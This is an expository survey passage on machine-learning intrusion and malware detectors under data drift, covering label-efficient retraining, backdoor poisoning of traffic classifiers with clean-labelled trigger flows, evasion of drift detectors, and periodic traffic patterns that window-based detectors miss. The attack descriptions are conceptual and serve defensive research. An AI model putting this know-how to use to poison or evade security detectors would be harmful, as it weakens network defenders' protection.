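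### Retraining with few labels

Daily retraining is practical only if somebody can label the new traffic. Active learning reduces this work by choosing the flows most worth labeling. Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how much detectors' performance drops without such updates. A detector trained on the 2017 dataset had an F1 of 0.99 on that dataset and 0.61 on the 2018 one. On real records from an internet provider, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.69 between July and August.

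A common approach is to label the flows that the detector classifies with the least confidence. Gupta and colleagues place OWAD, an update method from 2023, in this group. The approach fails when the detector misclassifies a new attack with high confidence, because it then leaves those flows unlabeled. On the 2018 data, a method of this kind used 578 of its 799 labels on one type of flood and none on bot traffic or FTP password guessing.

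Their own system, NetGuard, selects flows for labelling without using the detector's confidence. It fits one statistical model to the old traffic and another to the new, then picks flows that are unlike the training data and lie in sparse regions. With about the same number of labels, it chose flows from every class. A generative model then produces artificial examples of each attack that makes up less than 5% of the data, guided by the newly labelled flows.

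NetGuard raised the overall F1 on the 2018 data from 0.60 to 0.86, but some rare attacks remained hard to detect. F1 for infiltration, for instance, rose from 0.001 to only 0.30. Roughly three quarters of the 100,000 flows in the 2018 sample were attacks, so 800 labels were bound to include many of them. In a network where one flow in a thousand is malicious, 800 labels would probably include far fewer.

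Gupta and colleagues assume that all labels are correct, and their test has no attacker trying to influence the choice of flows. Such an attacker could send many strange but harmless flows to use up the analysts' time. Both strategies are vulnerable to this, but NetGuard may be more so, because an attacker can make a flow look strange without knowing anything about the detector.

### Backdoors in the retraining data

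Strange but harmless flows can waste labels, and an attacker can also use them to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that leaves a model working normally until an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The attacker doesn't need any false labels. If the trigger appears in harmless flows, analysts will correctly label them benign, and the model may learn that the trigger is a sign of harmless traffic. Malicious flows that carry the trigger can then pass as benign.

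Yudin and colleagues tested such backdoors on a neural network that separates ordinary applications, such as Gmail and Skype, from botnets. They put the trigger in 5% of the benign training samples. The attack worked more than 75% of the time on eight of the twelve models, where 77% to 86% of malicious samples with the trigger passed as benign. Accuracy on samples without the trigger was 97% to 99.5%, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

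Their defence adds noise to a sample and watches the detector's malware score. It replaces a growing number of the sample's most influential bytes with bytes from random malicious traffic and calculates

change = 100% × |average score with noise − score without noise| / |score without noise|

The noise destroys the trigger, so the score changes sharply for a sample that passes only because of it. In one test that replaced 100 bytes, the score changed by about 225% for samples with the trigger, 150% for Gmail traffic, which was absent from the training data, and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic.

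The trigger and natural drift can be told apart, but only by a narrow margin. The best alarm thresholds across the models were between 140% and 160%, close to the value for Gmail, so a new application could cause false alarms. The gap between drift and familiar traffic was also unreliable. When the researchers left out a botnet called Tinba instead of Gmail, its score changed no more than that of familiar traffic.

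Detectors built only for drift or only for poisoning did worse. DUBIOUS, which detects poisoned samples, caught 96% of them but made errors on 32% of all samples, mostly by rejecting benign traffic. Its error rate was 72% in a test where Gmail was the unfamiliar traffic. CADE, a drift detector, could not reliably tell drifting Android apps from poisoned ones.

The noise test probably would not stop an attacker from planting a backdoor during retraining. Yudin and colleagues assume that the model already contains the backdoor, and the test works by disrupting it. When harmless flows with a new trigger first arrive, the model has not yet learned the trigger, so the noise has nothing to disrupt. The test could still catch malicious flows that use the backdoor and keep them out of later training.

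### Attacks on the drift detector

Drift detectors often decide which samples analysts examine, so an attacker may have to fool two models at once. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied this with Windows and Android malware in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. Analysts could examine only the 500 most drifted samples, out of about 6,200 new Windows files or 4,100 new Android apps. An attack succeeded if the classifier labeled the malware benign and the drift detector left it out of those 500. The attacker knew a random 10% of the training data and had to build stand-in models from it.

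Larger changes to a file generally make it easier to get past a classifier, but with CADE as the drift detector, the attack success rate on Windows malware fell once the changes were large enough. CADE compresses each file into a short list of numbers and measures how far they are from the centre of each known class. Large changes gave the files values absent from CADE's training data, so it placed them far from every centre, and they went into the analysts' queue.

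Poisoning could backfire in the same way. Adding more of the attacker's samples, which were benign files with a trigger, sometimes lowered the success rate. CADE also learns to reconstruct each file from its short list of numbers, so it has to keep the poisoned files distinct from one another. The region around the benign centre has too little room for that, and CADE moved files with the trigger further out.

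Large changes could still succeed against a different drift detector, Transcendent, which is based on conformal prediction. In these tests, Transcendent used the distance to a decision boundary. A file far from every known class can also be far from the boundary on the benign side, and Transcendent then treats it as typical.

In this study, unfamiliarity sometimes helps the defender, as it did when random padding made malicious traffic easier to catch. An attack that makes its inputs less like the training data may fool the classifier more thoroughly, but a distance-based check can also detect it more easily. Yang and colleagues disguised malware from the training period, so their result concerns attacks on a drift detector and does not show how well such attacks work after natural drift.

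An attacker may also be able to evade the drift detector entirely. Most drift detectors compare a recent window of data with a reference window. Suppose that 20% of a network's traffic is of some unusual kind from midnight to noon and none is from noon to midnight. A detector that compares the last 24 hours with the 24 hours before finds 10% in both windows whenever it runs, so it never raises an alarm even though the traffic changes twice a day.

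*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* generalises this example. With unlimited data, a detector of this type misses a change exactly when every pair of windows it compares contains the same average mix of data. A better statistical test does not help, because the problem is the choice of windows. Some tests also miss other changes, such as tests that check one feature at a time and so miss changes in how features are correlated.

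One remedy is to combine detectors with different windows, since a change then goes undetected only if all of them miss it. In tests on artificial data, a detector whose reference window was the first 100 samples missed a repeating change, but the same detector with a reference window of 150 samples found it almost every time. The other remedy is a detector that looks for any change inside a single window, which does not have this kind of blind spot.

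However, operators sometimes want a blind spot. The same study looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows a daily and weekly rhythm. With one-day windows, the detector raised alarms at weekends, and with one-week windows it mainly found the leak. Network traffic also has a weekly rhythm, so an operator might choose one-week windows to avoid weekend alarms, but would then miss a malicious pattern that repeated every week. A detector that looked for changes within each week could expose the pattern, but it would probably also raise an alarm every weekend.
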